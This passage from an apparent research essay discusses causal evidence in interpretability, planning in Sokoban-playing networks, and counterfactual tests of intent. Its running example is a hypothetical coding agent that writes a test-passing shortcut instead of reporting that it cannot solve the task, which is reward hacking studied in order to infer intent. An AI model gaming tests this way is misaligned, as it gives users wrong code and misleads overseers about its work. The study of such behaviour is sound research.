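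Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations that fit it, so large language models may be less ambiguous than these toy networks. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why. They also accept that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control behaviour. But uniqueness matters for a claim about planning, where the rival explanation is often that the model has recognized a type of situation. The best way to decide between the two is an experiment for which they predict different results.

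### Matching claims to evidence

In the refusal example from the first chapter, Joshi and colleagues place probes, interventions and claims about a single run on different rungs of the causal ladder. They add that evidence from the right rung can still be insufficient. For instance, patching a layer can show that the layer affects refusal, but not that the model needs the layer to refuse. A steering vector lets researchers influence refusal, but it may or may not correspond to the variable that the model itself uses.

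One study compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the method supports, for instance when a paper patches some components and then calls them "the circuit". Excluding common turns of phrase lowers the figure to 47.0%. Language models did most of the labelling and agreed only moderately, and authors may use words like "encodes" loosely. The study therefore measures how easily readers could be misled, not how many findings are wrong.

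Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten papers for a section stating the assumptions under which a result would support a causal claim. None had one, although six discussed some assumptions. One person coded the papers, which were not a random sample. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but it used only abstracts and basic details, so it could have missed sections in the main text.

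They propose that a paper should:

1. say in the abstract whether it claims a cause or only an association;
2. name the method that is supposed to establish the cause;
3. list the assumptions in their own section, with reasons to believe them;
4. test each main assumption, show how much the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

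The assumptions for the "Mary and John" circuit would include that the listed heads make up the whole circuit and that patching doesn't activate a pathway the model normally doesn't use. Gong and colleagues' backups and Grant and colleagues' unit 3 show how each assumption could fail.

One objection is that authors would paste the same paragraph into every paper. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should look for real tests rather than a completed checklist, which works only if reviewers do so. Stating an assumption lets other researchers challenge it, though it doesn't make the assumption true.

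In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) adds that researchers should state which inputs and interventions a result averages over and give a margin of error. With the paper's simplest formula, a success rate from 100 independent tests has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing this to 5 points takes about 740 tests.

### What makes a causal signal a plan

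To count as a plan, a signal that passes all these checks must also represent a later outcome, and that representation must shape the steps in between. A third test is whether the signal adjusts when an obstacle appears, which helps distinguish a plan from a memorized routine. The "desperate" signal affects cheating but has not been shown to represent a later outcome.

The most complete tests so far come from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. Earlier work had shown that such networks solve more puzzles when they get extra time to compute, but rules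 of thumb might also explain this improvement.

Bush and colleagues trained probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000. The probes predicted, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes on the activations did far better than probes on the board. This baseline is weak because the board probes were given only one square or a three-by-three patch, while the activations for a square can reflect the whole board. More persuasively, the predicted pushes usually formed paths from boxes to targets.

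In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found these paths in a similar network without using probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a certain direction. Some of these "path channels" hold moves more than ten steps away. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, one of these long-term channels holds the second move before the first has happened.

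To test whether the network uses these paths over many steps, the researchers erased what selected channels had stored from earlier moves, then let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This keeps the activations closer to natural ones than setting them to zero would. Erasing the path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

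They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time for the channels that hold box paths, and 99.7% of the time for a group that holds only the next move. A researcher who ranked signals only by how well they control the next action would therefore mistake the second group for the plan, even though it contains nothing about later steps.

The evidence on how the network handles obstacles comes partly from its weights. The network extends paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Where a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path replace it. Bush and colleagues show an example in which the agent first plans a short route that won't work, then replaces it with a longer one, but they chose their examples by hand. A more direct test would add a wall partway through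 many games and check whether the stored path changes before the agent reaches the wall.

The network rejects blocked paths, but it is still unclear whether it chooses among workable ones by comparing their consequences. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the plan gets closer to the agent's eventual moves with each round of computation. It also reports searching for a representation of how good each plan is and not finding one. Sokoban is an unusually easy case to study because each square has its own place in the network's memory. Nobody knows where to look for the equivalent in a language model that is fixing a bug.

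### Changing what the action would achieve

Testing for intent means changing what an action would bring about. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) give a formal version in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Suppose an agent chooses action *a*, which leads to outcome *O*. Now imagine that *O* will happen whatever the agent does. If some other action would then be at least as good for the agent, it did *a* in order to affect *O*:

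$$\max_{a'}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u \mid do(a'),\ O \text{ fixed as under } a\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[u \mid do(a)\big]$$

Here *u* is how much the agent values the result, and *a′* ranges over its other options. The full definition also covers outcomes that explain the action only when taken together.

Suppose the coding agent that can't solve its task honestly within the time limit assigns a value of 10 to passing the tests and −1 to writing the shortcut. It can write the shortcut, for a total of 9, or report the problem, for a total of 0, so it writes the shortcut. If the tests were going to pass anyway, the shortcut would still total 9, but the report would total 10. The agent would then report the problem instead, which shows that it wrote the shortcut in order to pass the tests.

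The shortcut also gives wrong answers to anyone who later uses the code on other lists. If those wrong answers were going to happen anyway, the shortcut would still be worth 9 and the report 0, so the agent would still choose the shortcut. By this definition, it didn't intend the wrong answers, even if it foresaw them.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act* and use it to infer the intentions of language models and other trained agents from their behaviour. In their account, an agent's intentions depend on how it believes its actions affect the world. If a researcher secretly disables the shortcut and the agent writes it again, the agent may not know that the shortcut no longer works. The researcher therefore has to tell the agent, or let it find out, and then watch its next attempt.

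In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask a broader question: which systems count as agents? They answer, roughly, that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. One of their examples is a mouse that goes left or right to find cheese and would change direction if someone moved the cheese. A trained network may need further training to adapt to such a change.

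### Why one environment isn't enough

Suppose three coding agents write the same shortcut for different reasons. A researcher could put each of them in three environments:

| Agent | Shortcut passes | Shortcut no longer passes | Everything passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts to pass the tests | shortcut | tries something else | reports the problem |
| Acts from habit | shortcut | shortcut | shortcut |
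| Acts to submit the fastest code | shortcut | shortcut | shortcut |

A record of the first environment contains only the first column, where the agents are identical. More runs or a full recording of the activations would not help, because the record would still have no case in which the shortcut failed. Similarly, a heating timer that happened to match the weather would leave the same record as a thermostat. The other two environments distinguish the first agent from the others, but separating the last two agents requires a fourth environment, in which an honest solution runs faster than the shortcut.

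Language models choose their words partly at random, so researchers would compare how often the agent takes the shortcut in each environment. Arghal and colleagues similarly counted how often their agent still fetched the key after they removed the locked door.

These tests don't require access to activations, so outsiders can run them on proprietary models. They also avoid most of the problems with editing activations, because a changed task is an ordinary input that the model processes as usual. Any compensation inside the model is part of the behaviour being tested. People also judge each other's intentions without observing what happens in the brain, largely by asking what someone would have done in different circumstances.

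Behavioural tests have their own weaknesses. Researchers can try only some environments, and an agent may not believe that every submission will pass, or may behave better because the offer looks like a test. Researchers also can't tell much from behaviour about when the agent settled on an action. An agent that reconsiders from scratch at every step could pass the test for intent without storing a plan. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the Sokoban network even though it already behaved like a planner.
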